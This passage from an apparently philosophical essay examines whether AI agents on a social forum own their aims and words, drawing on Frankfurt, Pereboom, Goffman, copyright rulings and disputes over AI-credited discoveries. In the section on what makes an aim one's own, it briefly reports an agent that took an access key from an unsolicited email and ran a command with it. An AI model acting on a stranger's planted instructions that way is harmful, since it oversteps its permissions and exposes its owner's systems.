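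Employment is less simple because an act can belong to both the employee and the employer. A hotel gives its receptionist an aim, to fill the rooms, and a manner, cheerful and formal. When the receptionist books in a guest, the hotel has taken a booking too, because the receptionist has authority to act for it. Armies go further by trying to remake a recruit's character and then supplying the aims by order. Yet a soldier who shoots a prisoner on command has still shot someone. The principle from the Nuremberg trials that orders are no excuse where the soldier had a real choice only makes sense if obeying an order is something the soldier does.

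A defender of the argument can answer that the receptionist and the soldier arrived with aims of their own, such as earning a wage, and could have refused, whereas a Moltbook agent has only what people gave it. That difference is real, but it doesn't apply to the daughter, who got all her early values from her upbringing and from genes she didn't choose. The defender might then say that she has had years to reconsider those values. This is a reasonable answer, but it abandons the rule, because it makes ownership depend on what someone can do with an aim after receiving it.

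An early form of the puppetry argument appears in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. His question implies that if instruction rules out originality, people have none either.

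Turing also considered a weaker version of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, and he thought that people who expect otherwise assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This reply is less convincing, because a die can surprise us without originating anything. But his point about consequences does apply to operators, since someone who wrote every word of an agent's SOUL.md file may have no idea what the agent will say when it reads a thread about a lost hard disk.

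Lovelace was describing a machine whose programmer knows the procedure, so her remark fits a posting script well. Nobody knows how to write out the steps a language model uses to produce a sentence about backups, which the model acquired in training. Turing expected something like this of machines that learn, and wrote that their teachers would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

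### What makes an aim one's own

For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, ownership depends on a person's attitude to their own motives. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls a wish of this kind, about which desire should move one to act, a second-order volition. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a force he has disowned. A willing addict has the same craving, is glad to act on it and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions and follows whichever desire is strongest.

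Frankfurt later argued that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire. If he is right, the fact that an operator wrote an agent's first aims doesn't stop those aims from becoming the agent's own.

Suppose the operator wrote "Win every argument" in an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md, and after a week of quarrels the agent replaces the line with "Concede when the other side is right". This looks like a second-order volition, since the agent seems to have considered one of its motives and replaced it, but the edit could have another cause. The operator may have told the agent to revise its persona every week, or a stranger's post may have persuaded it to make the change. Agents do act on strangers' messages. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that took an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

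An observer could learn more by restoring the old line without telling the agent. If the agent again objects to the line and removes it, for similar reasons and in several separate sessions, it has something like a settled attitude to its motives. If it goes back to winning arguments, it resembles a wanton, which acts on whatever line it finds in the file.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only one more desire, so it's unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. The same problem arises with an agent's files. If AGENTS.md contains a rule about when to rewrite SOUL.md, and the operator wrote both, the rule is no more the agent's own than the file it governs. Frankfurt eventually answered that the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning satisfied with a desire and not inclined to change it. A software agent that is satisfied with its rules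 is hard to tell apart from one that has never had a reason to examine them.

Michael Bratman's account in *Structures of Agency* (2007) relies on planning over time. A self-governing policy, in his terms, is a standing commitment about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone with a policy of giving no weight to anger still gets angry, but doesn't treat the anger as a reason to hit back. Such a policy represents the person's own standpoint because it gives her life continuity. She remembers adopting it, plans around it, and keeps it unless she finds a reason to change.

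Standing instructions can do some of this for a model that begins each session with no memory. In the OpenLife project, a five-minute timer at first woke one agent dozens of times a night, and it used much of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL.md around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Text that sami wrote in one session therefore shaped later ones, which is much of what Bratman asks of a policy. He would also want the policy to withstand passing influences and to affect how the agent weighs considerations in deciding what to do. Writing a self-description doesn't guarantee either, because the agent can ignore what it wrote.

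Permission to edit the file is therefore neither enough nor strictly necessary. An agent might adopt a line its operator wrote as its own without changing it, as an employee can come to believe in the company handbook. The same is true of the file that gave MJ Rathbun its character. Both accounts also assume that the agent has desires or intentions, and whether a language model has them is disputed.

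### Manipulation and upbringing

Frankfurt held that the history of a desire is irrelevant to whether an act is the person's own. On this view, if a hidden manipulator implanted both a desire and the victim's approval of it, the resulting act would still count as the victim's own. Derk Pereboom thought this unacceptable, and in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he used such cases to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine them all. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. Plum is sane, can respond to reasons, and approves of the desire he acts on.

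1. Neuroscientists control Plum's thinking from moment to moment with a radio-like device, and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists built Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They have not interfered since.
3. Plum's family and community drilled selfish reasoning into him when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything, and those causes led him to reason selfishly.

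Plum doesn't seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between each case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele reduces the manipulation to a single moment. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows every fact and law of a deterministic universe, so she can create a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a self-controlled man who will deliberate carefully and bring that event about. The argument's first premise is that Ernie isn't free or responsible, because of how Diana made him. The second is that he doesn't differ in any way that matters from someone who grew from an ordinary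 zygote in the same universe. The conclusion is that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible. Mele sets out the argument without endorsing it.

Neither argument supports the puppetry argument. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible, but Plum still kills White in all four cases, and in the fourth the killing couldn't be anyone else's act. If manipulation makes an agent a puppet and is no different from an ordinary upbringing, then the operators are puppets too, because causes outside their control shaped the instructions they wrote. Anyone who claims that only the agents are puppets has to find a difference between the two kinds of influence.

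Michael McKenna accepts that Pereboom's cases are alike and argues that Plum may be responsible in all of them. Other philosophers deny the likeness, as Mele did for brainwashing in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who formed her values over many years. Brainwashers hired by the dean implant the same values overnight in her easy-going colleague Beth. Mele argues that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. Ordinary upbringing mostly works through a child's growing judgement. But this reply doesn't help with Ernie, because a zygote has no judgement to bypass.

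Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) offer a reply that also covers Ernie. They argue that the source of an act is whatever the act depends on most reliably across a range of circumstances. If Diana had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote, and if the circumstances had been different, she would have adjusted her design so that the event still happened. Ernie's act therefore depends more reliably on Diana's plan than on anything in Ernie. Parents don't have that control over what their daughter does with a wallet thirty years later. But a freak storm could have assembled exactly the same zygote. The resulting Ernie would live the same life and think the same thoughts, so it seems strange that he would be free when Diana's Ernie isn't.

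Operators can influence an agent in ways that resemble Pereboom's first three cases. Prompting it at each step is like using the radio device. An operator who rejects drafts until the account posts one particular sentence will get that sentence whatever the thread is about, so by Deery and Nahmias's standard, the operator is the source of the post.

Instructions written once are more like the programming in the second case, but most operators are nothing like Diana. An operator who writes "be witty about computing" and leaves the agent running has no particular remark in mind. If the thread is about passwords instead of a hard disk, the agent writes a different post, although the operator's wishes are the same. An operator closer to Diana could test a file of instructions on fifty sample threads and rewrite it until the agent insulted a chosen rival every time. That operator could then leave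 the agent running for a month and still be the source of the insults.

Training is the closest parallel to Plum's childhood drilling. It goes deeper than either kind of prompting because it forms the dispositions with which a model interprets its instructions. But the operator didn't do the training. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the owner, who shapes an agent through its files and permissions, from the provider, the company that trained the model. The provider influences every post without having any particular one in mind. On Moltbook, the forum's instruction file also influences what agents post. If supplying an agent's aims and character were enough to make its conduct one's own, a single remark about backups would belong to the operator, the provider and the forum's owner all at once.

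### How far owners shape their agents

Researchers can partly measure how much of an agent's character comes from its owner. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners through the X accounts that owners use to claim them. They compared each agent's posts from the forum's first week with up to ten recent posts by its owner, on 43 features such as how often the writer mentions cryptocurrency, how negative the tone is and how many capital letters the writer uses. Then they checked whether owners who scored high on a feature had agents that also scored high.

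Luo and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between owners and their agents for 37 of the 43 features. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067. The highest, for capital letters, was 0.174, so even there the owner's rank accounts for about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranks. These figures probably understate the links, because the median agent had written only two posts. For comparison, they cite an estimate that one person's style on two platforms correlates at about 0.10 to 0.15. The resemblance was also specific to the real pairs. When they shuffled owners and agents at random 10,000 times, the real correlations stayed above the shuffled level for all 37 features.

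Some of these "agents" may have been owners posting by hand, which would also produce a resemblance. Luo and colleagues removed 942 accounts whose timing looked human, and 36 of the 37 correlations remained significant. In a stricter test they removed 2,142 accounts, and 32 remained significant. They also checked whether owners had written the resemblance into their agents' instructions by looking at the roughly 5,300 agents without a public bio, and still found 33 of the correlations. That is weak evidence, because an agent with no bio can still have a long SOUL.md, which outsiders can't read. They also argue that the influence must run from owner to agent because the owners' posts came first, but they did not limit their sample to posts from before the agents joined.

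Resemblance is also different from control. A shy accountant who instructs an agent to play an outspoken preacher has chosen its whole character, but this study would find no resemblance between them. An owner can also leave traces in an agent's posts unintentionally, through old conversations and files on the computer. Luo and colleagues had a model search the posts for private information about owners, and it found some for 34.6% of the agents, including details of illnesses and debts. A second model classed 47.4% of the revealing posts as negative or mocking towards the owner. Few owners are likely to have ordered such posts, even though they supplied the material.

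In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago asked owners directly and also measured how varied agents' texts were. From 13.5 million posts and comments made between January and June 2026, they picked out 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule. They turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between texts. Identical texts are 0 apart on this scale, and unrelated posts by two Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. In one group that the team followed for eight weeks, an agent's texts from a single week were on average 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's. Agents became more repetitive over their first four weeks, with the distance falling by about 0.013 a week. However, about one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for variety and for being unlike other agents.

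Eleven owners were interviewed about what they contributed to their agents, and 53 of another 285 invited to take a survey gave usable replies. Of those 53, 28 had given the agent material of their own, 24 had given it a persona, and 15 had done neither. Fifty had changed the agent's set-up at some point, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. Owners of more varied agents didn't step in noticeably more often than the rest, but they were more likely to have changed the model's settings, tools or sources of information.

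The owners interviewed directed their agents in several ways. One had set his agent to talk about the cost of food, noticed that it was repeating itself, and widened its subject to finance. Another avoided giving his agent any task and talked to it about books instead. A third supplied his agent with theology and slug biology and was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. A fourth wanted promotion for his business and didn't much care what his agent said. His agent replied, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine," when he asked it some questions at the team's request.

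That reply describes a division of labour, but it isn't independent evidence of one, because the owner's instructions may have taught the agent to describe itself that way. The owners were also a select group. The 11 interviewees were all men, most of them worked in technology, and the survey covered only agents that stood out from their peers. Moltbook also keeps no record of whether an owner drafted or edited a post. Even so, the answers support a modest version of the puppetry argument's first line, since most of these owners supplied a subject, some material or a persona, and most kept adjusting them. The answers don't support the claim that a person directs everything an agent does.

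Masumori and colleagues studied what agents do when nobody gives them tasks. They ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026 and classified some 10,500 of the agents' messages on Discord, a chat service. A message counted as a reaction if anyone had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first almost all the messages were reactions, but by June most were spontaneous.

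The count is a rough measure of operational independence. A thoughtful answer that arrives after twenty minutes counts as spontaneous, and so would every line from a posting script in a quiet channel. The count is little help in telling whose aims the agents were pursuing. The researchers assigned no tasks, but they built each agent around its own survival and charged it for every call to the model, with an empty budget counting as death. When sami compiled its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5, it was pursuing an aim that its designers had given it good reason to have. The book was sami's idea, in the sense that nobody had asked for one. No agent earned enough to live on, and from May the researchers paid each a daily allowance of $15. The agents also depended on people to open accounts and to make many of the changes they requested, so if any of those requests expressed an agent's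 own aim, the agent had little independence in pursuing it.

The sharpest rise in spontaneous messages came after the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions in late April. OpenClaw's standard prompt had described the agent as a personal assistant and included the line "You have no independent goals". The researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as artificial life "living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the behavior emerged by itself and how much the new wording caused. The earlier record has the same problem, because an agent that speaks only when spoken to may be following its prompt. Shapira's agents also ran on OpenClaw, so a similar default prompt may explain some of their passivity.

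## Whose words they are

Knowing whose purpose a post served doesn't tell us whose words it contains. An operator can supply all of an agent's aims without writing any of its sentences, just as a speechwriter can write every sentence of a speech that serves somebody else's aims. The sociologist Erving Goffman addressed the same problem in human speech by dividing the speaker into three roles in his essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk* (1981).

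### Animator, author and principal

The animator utters the words. Goffman calls the animator "the talking machine" and allows that a loudspeaker or a telephone can share this role. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words state and who is committed to them, usually in a particular capacity. In a committee meeting, one person can speak first as treasurer and then as a parent, which changes the principal even though the same person is still choosing and speaking the words.

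In casual talk one person usually fills all three roles, so we rarely notice them. Different people fill them when a minister reads out a speech that an aide wrote. The minister is the animator and the principal, and the aide is the author. The aide may disagree with every line, but journalists will hold the minister to the speech. If an interpreter translates it into French as the minister talks, the interpreter is a second animator, who chooses the French words but takes no position on the speech's content.

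One sentence can also have two speakers in ordinary conversation. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a recording in which Ann repeats a tactless question that her husband Don once asked friends about the wallpaper in their new house. Ann animates the question, but Don composed it and is responsible for it. The way Ann tells the story also shows what she thinks of the question. Her listeners can tell the two speakers apart because she makes clear that she is quoting Don. A post on Moltbook has an account name but nothing to show whether one party is quoting another.

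The roles in the three arrangements look like this:

| | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten speech | The minister | The aide | The minister |
| Posting script | The script | The operator | The operator |
| Hand relay | The operator | The model | The operator, if the post goes out under the operator's own name; otherwise unclear |
| Agent loop | The software around the model | The model, within its instructions | Unclear |

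The posting script is like an answering machine that plays its owner's greeting. In the hand relay, an operator who posts the model's remark under their own name is in the minister's position. But on Moltbook the remark appears under an agent's name, so readers take the agent for the principal, while the chatbot that wrote the remark has no connection to the forum and the operator may not believe it.

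Goffman defines the author as the person who chooses both the point and the words. When the operator dictates the point of a post and the model words it, neither is the whole author by that definition.

The three roles also leave out the decision to publish. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's suggestion that Goffman's idea could extend from speaking to all human action. This extension might give a role to someone who approves a post but neither writes nor sends it.

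### Whether a model can be a principal

A principal must be able to take a position, and the simplest way to do so is to assert something. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can make assertions.

Much of the case against treating a model's output as its own assertions depends on what an assertion commits a speaker to. Robert Brandom argued in *Asserting* (1983) that whoever asserts a claim entitles others to rely on it and takes on a duty to defend it if challenged. If I tell you a bridge is open and you drive ten miles to find it shut, you can complain to me, and you'll trust me less next time. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, set two conditions for making assertions. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the parties it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained only to continue text fail the first condition.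 Further training for accuracy may enable a model to meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model still fails the second.

It is also unclear what would be making the assertion. The same model can run thousands of Moltbook accounts, and it may produce posts praising backups on one and mocking them on another, depending on each agent's SOUL.md. The "I" in these posts may be more like a character's. Goffman noted that parents speak for their children's dolls, teddy bears "and now toy robots", and nobody attributes the opinions to the toys.

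The case for treating the agent as the principal begins with how people use these systems. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a pharmacy opens on Sundays, and finds it shut, will complain that the chatbot was wrong, a complaint that would make no sense about a pair of dice. An agent in a loop can do more than a chatbot. If readers dispute its remark about backups, it may offer evidence or withdraw the claim on its next visit, and it can record the correction in MEMORY.md so that later sessions keep to it. This also answers much of the worry about thousands of accounts, because the proposed principal is one agent with its own files and history, not the model that all of them share.

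A principal needn't be a single mind. A company, for example, can promise refunds, and customers can hold it to the promise whatever its employees believe. But that works because the company has money to lose and staff who can pay the refunds. A Moltbook agent can lose votes or its account, but this probably isn't a penalty unless the loss matters to the agent or at least changes what it does.

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne found strong arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, and proposed a middle category of "proto-assertion", based on how children come to make assertions. That category seems about right for an agent that answers challenges, but too generous for a chat model whose words a person has pasted into a forum, because nobody there can challenge the model.

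Sometimes a model speaks for a party that clearly can be a principal. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. No employee had written the chatbot's answer, but it appeared on the airline's site as the airline's own information.

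An OpenClaw agent usually posts in its own name, not as its operator's spokesman. If the operator never adopted the remark about backups and the agent can't fully commit itself to anything, the remark has an author but no full principal. A phrasebook sentence such as "My aunt has lost her umbrella" also has an author but states nobody's position.

### Sixteen drafts and a short prompt

People who use models often say that they wrote the result because they chose it or asked for it. Information theory offers a rough way to compare contributions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N drafts supplies at most log₂ N bits. For 16 drafts the maximum is 4 bits, because four questions that each halve the pile would identify the choice. Approving or rejecting a single draft supplies at most 1 bit, and less if the answer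 is predictable. An operator who approves 95% of drafts supplies about 0.29 bits per decision on average.

The text of a post holds far more information than the choice of which draft to publish. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from how well people could guess English passages letter by letter that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, with bounds of roughly 0.6 and 1.3. A 600-character post therefore holds roughly 600 bits, and a person who picks it from 16 drafts supplies at most four of them, less than 1%.

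If the operator picks one of 16 openings, then one of 16 continuations, and so on for 150 rounds, those choices could supply all 600 bits. Each choice would cover about four characters, which is close to typing, where a person picks one character at a time from a keyboard. Selecting therefore becomes composing gradually, with no particular number of choices marking the change.

A prompt can contribute more to a post than a selection does. At about one bit per character, "Write a post saying that a backup nobody has tested is worthless" holds about 64 bits, roughly a tenth of what the finished post holds. Yet it determines nearly everything in the post that a reader would remember or dispute. Most of the other bits determine details such as whether to open with an anecdote and whether to write "often" or "usually". A different model given the same prompt would have made the same point in mostly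 different words. If the operator had asked for a defence of untested backups, the post would have argued the opposite.

A single bit can matter more than all the rest. Suppose an aide drafts two letters, one accepting a peace offer and one refusing it, and the minister signs one. The minister has supplied one bit and decided whether the war goes on. By contrast, 600 characters picked at random from the alphabet and the space are meaningless, though they hold about 2,850 bits.

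Bits measure how hard a text is to predict, and that depends partly on who is predicting it. A model with its randomness switched off will normally give the same reply to the same prompt. For someone with a copy of that model, the post adds no information to the prompt, but it would be odd to conclude that the person who typed the prompt composed every sentence. The bit count is most useful as an upper limit on how much a person could have shaped the wording. Someone who only approved a draft can't have shaped its wording in detail, though the approval may still have been the most important thing anyone did.

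### Where copyright law draws its line

Copyright requires an author, so American officials and judges have had to decide how much a person must contribute to a work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had produced, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, Thaler's application listed the machine as sole author and Thaler only as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023.

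In 2025 the appeals court in Washington agreed, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires an eligible work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits, so the Court could still take up the question in another case.

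The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which, for example, ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime. That makes little sense for a machine. The judges could therefore accept that the Creativity Machine had made the picture alone and still deny that it was the legal author. The phrase "in the first instance" allows for the rule that an employer is the legal author of what employees write for their jobs. A company can thus be the legal author of a speech that, on Goffman's division, one of its employees authored. The court did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office.

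Most disputes about agents and relays involve a person who took part. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed these cases in a January 2025 report. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), explains that copyright protects AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". That can happen if a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or if the person creatively arranges or modifies the output. According to a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), prompts alone don't give the user enough control, at least with the technology generally available at the time.

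The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand. The Office also rejected the idea that rewriting a prompt many times makes the user an author, reasoning that more attempts produce more pictures to choose from without giving the user more control over any of them. In 2023 it had refused to register a picture by Jason Allen, who reported revising the prompt at least 624 times and wouldn't give up his claim to the parts the machine had generated.

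This test follows from an old rule that copyright covers the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. An operator who asks for a post about untested backups may own none of the text, even if the operator supplied its whole point. An operator who types forty sentences for a posting script can own the collection, although a single line, such as one about backups, is probably too short to protect by itself. If a model wrote the sentences and the operator arranged them creatively, the operator could own the arrangement but not the sentences.

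The test also gives the same result for an agent loop and a hand relay. The words came from the model in both cases, so by the Office's reasoning nobody owns them. The test doesn't settle who is responsible for a claim either, because a text nobody owns can still be libelous.

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. Under that rule, the operator has a good claim to be the legal author of most of what an agent posts.

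### Credit for an algorithm and an enzyme

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Whether this was possible had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

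They were open about all this, so the uncertainty is about what their byline means. The model supplied the main content, and the people shaped its presentation. They became the principals because readers will hold them responsible for any errors. Copyright would also favour them, since it covers the text they wrote and not the ideas they took from the model.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on a related problem, describes who did what in its acknowledgements. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered a first version of the algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The human authors simplified both and wrote the manuscript, which GPT-6 Astra proofread. The authors also checked the results and "take full responsibility for them", which is very nearly Goffman's definition of a principal.

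Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic credited its paper solely to Claude. The paper, released the same day as the spanning-tree paper, proved a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation. Anthropic's researchers had helped to improve the presentation. Khanna and colleagues contributed more than that to their paper, but they also used the byline to name the people who answer for the result, whereas Anthropic used it to name the system that found it. When Claude is the only author listed, readers have no obvious person to hold responsible for the claims. This matters less when a proof comes with a computer-checked version, because readers don't have to take the author's word for it.

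People disagree about what happened in Anthropic's biology work. On September 23, 2026, the company announced that Claude agents had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a gene-editing tool. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which became a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed the pattern and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic described its scientists' part as "only high-level direction".

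The scientists had told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for and given them five examples, but they didn't publish the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years and had described them to Claude in unpublished drafts. Mestre thought the drafts might somehow have entered Claude's training, but he found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

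Part of the dispute is about who was first. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed credit only for recognising the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre said his group had recognised the pattern more than a year earlier. If so, his group was first, but the agents could still have found the pattern independently.

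Mestre prefers an explanation based on prompting, and outside scientists emphasised different parts of the set-up. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift, because the agents received a broad direction and then had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Both observations can be true, but the biologists' knowledge could have shaped the search only if it reached the agents, for instance through the prompts or the five examples. Five examples contain few bits of information, but they could have guided the search strongly if they came from the same group of viruses as the eventual finding, and hardly at all if they were textbook cases from elsewhere.

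Publishing the prompts would settle much of this. Anthropic could also rerun the search with five different examples and see whether the agents still find the pattern. If they do, that would count against the idea that the original examples led them to it. It wouldn't rule out Mestre's other explanation, because a model that had learned from the drafts in training might find the pattern whatever examples it was given.

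## When a person passes on a machine's words

The person in a hand relay may paste in everything the model writes without reading it, or may rewrite nearly every sentence. Calling an account a hand relay therefore does not establish how much of each post is the person's own.

### Four kinds of relay

In a verbatim relay, the operator posts the model's text unchanged, whatever it says. An operator with a veto reads the text first, then posts it unchanged or not at all. An operator who selects asks for several drafts and posts one. An operator who edits changes the text before posting it, which can mean fixing a comma or reversing the model's claim.

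A post doesn't show whether the person who relayed it checked it first. An operator who pastes forty of a model's remarks in a row without changing a word may never have read them, or may have read them all carefully and found nothing to object to. The two cases differ in whether the operator would have held back a bad remark. A friend could test this by slipping in one that contains the operator's home address. If it appears on the forum, the operator could have vetoed remarks but wasn't checking them.

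### Replacing the person with a program

Many people feel that a post becomes partly a person's own work once a person has handled it. For a verbatim relay, there is a simple argument against this:

1. The operator posts exactly what the model writes, whatever it writes.
2. A program of a few lines could do the same, by taking the model's reply and sending it to Moltbook with the access key.
3. If the program took over from the operator, every post would keep the same content and wording.
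4. Nobody would say that the program composed the posts.
5. So the operator, who did the same job, didn't compose them either. Copying by hand does not by itself change who composed a text.

To judge whether a person who passes on a model's words also wrote them, we can ask how much of the person we would have to build into a program that replaced them. A program that copies the model's posts contains none of those posts, and it would work just as well if the model changed the subject. A program could also print a novel word for word, but it would have to contain the novel, which the novelist would still have written. So the fact that a program could produce the same output isn't enough to show that the words aren't the person's.

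| Kind of relay | What the operator does | What a program would need in order to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Posts whatever the model writes | The forum's address and the access key |
| With a veto | Posts the text unchanged or not at all | The operator's grounds for rejecting a text |
| With selection | Posts one of several drafts | The operator's taste |
| With editing | Changes the text, then posts it | The operator's sense of what is wrong with it, and the skill to put it right |

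The amounts vary a good deal within each row. A list of swear words could replace an operator who vetoes only swearing, and a spell checker could replace one who corrects only spelling. It would be much harder to replace an editor who notices that the model keeps weakening its best point and cuts the sentences that do it.

### What the person might add

Unlike the program, the operator could have refused to post a remark. That power affects whether readers see the text, but not what the text contains, just as a newspaper owner who could have stopped an article didn't write it. Over many posts, however, refusals do shape how an account appears. If a model writes 100 remarks, 30 of them rude, and the operator holds back the rude ones, the account looks polite because of the operator, who wrote none of the 70 remarks that readers see. A researcher who used the account to study how models behave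 would underestimate how often the model is rude.

The operator also chooses when to post. Often this only delays the post, as when the operator pastes in the day's remark after getting home from work, and a program with a timer would do equally well. But timing can also change what a remark means. The sentence about backups ordinarily reads as general advice, but it reads as mockery an hour after another user has lost ten years of photographs. An operator who waits for that moment is responsible for the insult, even though the model wrote the words. A program could replace this operator only if it could recognise when the sentence would be insulting.

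The operator also relays in the other direction, since a chat model with no connection to the forum sees people's replies only if the operator pastes them in. If the remark draws nine friendly replies and one hostile one, and the operator shows the model only the hostile one, the model will probably write something defensive. The model composes that post too, but the operator has largely determined its subject and tone. The argument therefore holds without qualification only if the operator copies faithfully in both directions, for example by always passing back the whole thread.

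Finally, the operator may be the only link between the model and the forum. Without someone to paste it, the remark would stay in a chat window, and no reply would reach the model. This shows that the post depended on the operator, but not that the operator wrote the words, since the post also depended on the operator's router. The objection is much stronger against a claim that the model was running by itself.

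The argument succeeds for authorship, but its consequences for agency and operational independence are different. Someone who copies a text verbatim, or approves a single text unchanged, adds nothing to its content or wording. Choosing among several texts adds a little, and editing adds whatever the changes amount to. The operator may still be the principal in Goffman's sense, but that depends on whether the operator stands behind the words, not on who passed them on.

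Who is acting depends partly on whether a person or a program posts the model's words. An operator who pastes in a remark intends to publish it, so on Davidson's account the operator has acted. A program could post the same words at the same hour, but nobody would decide at that hour to publish them. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the chat model alone isn't an agent on the forum. But if we count a person who faithfully copies text between the forum and the model as part of the system, the two together read the forum and act on it much as an agent loop does, only more slowly.

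A chat model has no operational independence when a human operator relays its posts. If a program replaces the operator and carries posts to and from the model, the same model runs unattended, though every post could still be word for word the same. Saying "a human posted that" therefore answers the claim that an AI was acting unattended, but not the claim that an AI wrote the post.

### The person in the Chinese room

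Someone who copies a model's post handles text that the model has already finished. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who carries out every step of producing a text and still doesn't know what it says.

In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room. Searle casts himself as this person in the original. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape. The occupant doesn't know that they call one batch a story, another batch questions and the rules a program. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned and storms out without paying. When the people outside ask in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, the occupant follows the rules and passes out a slip that says, in Chinese, that he didn't.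 With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle writes that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, the occupant is "simply an instantiation of the computer program".

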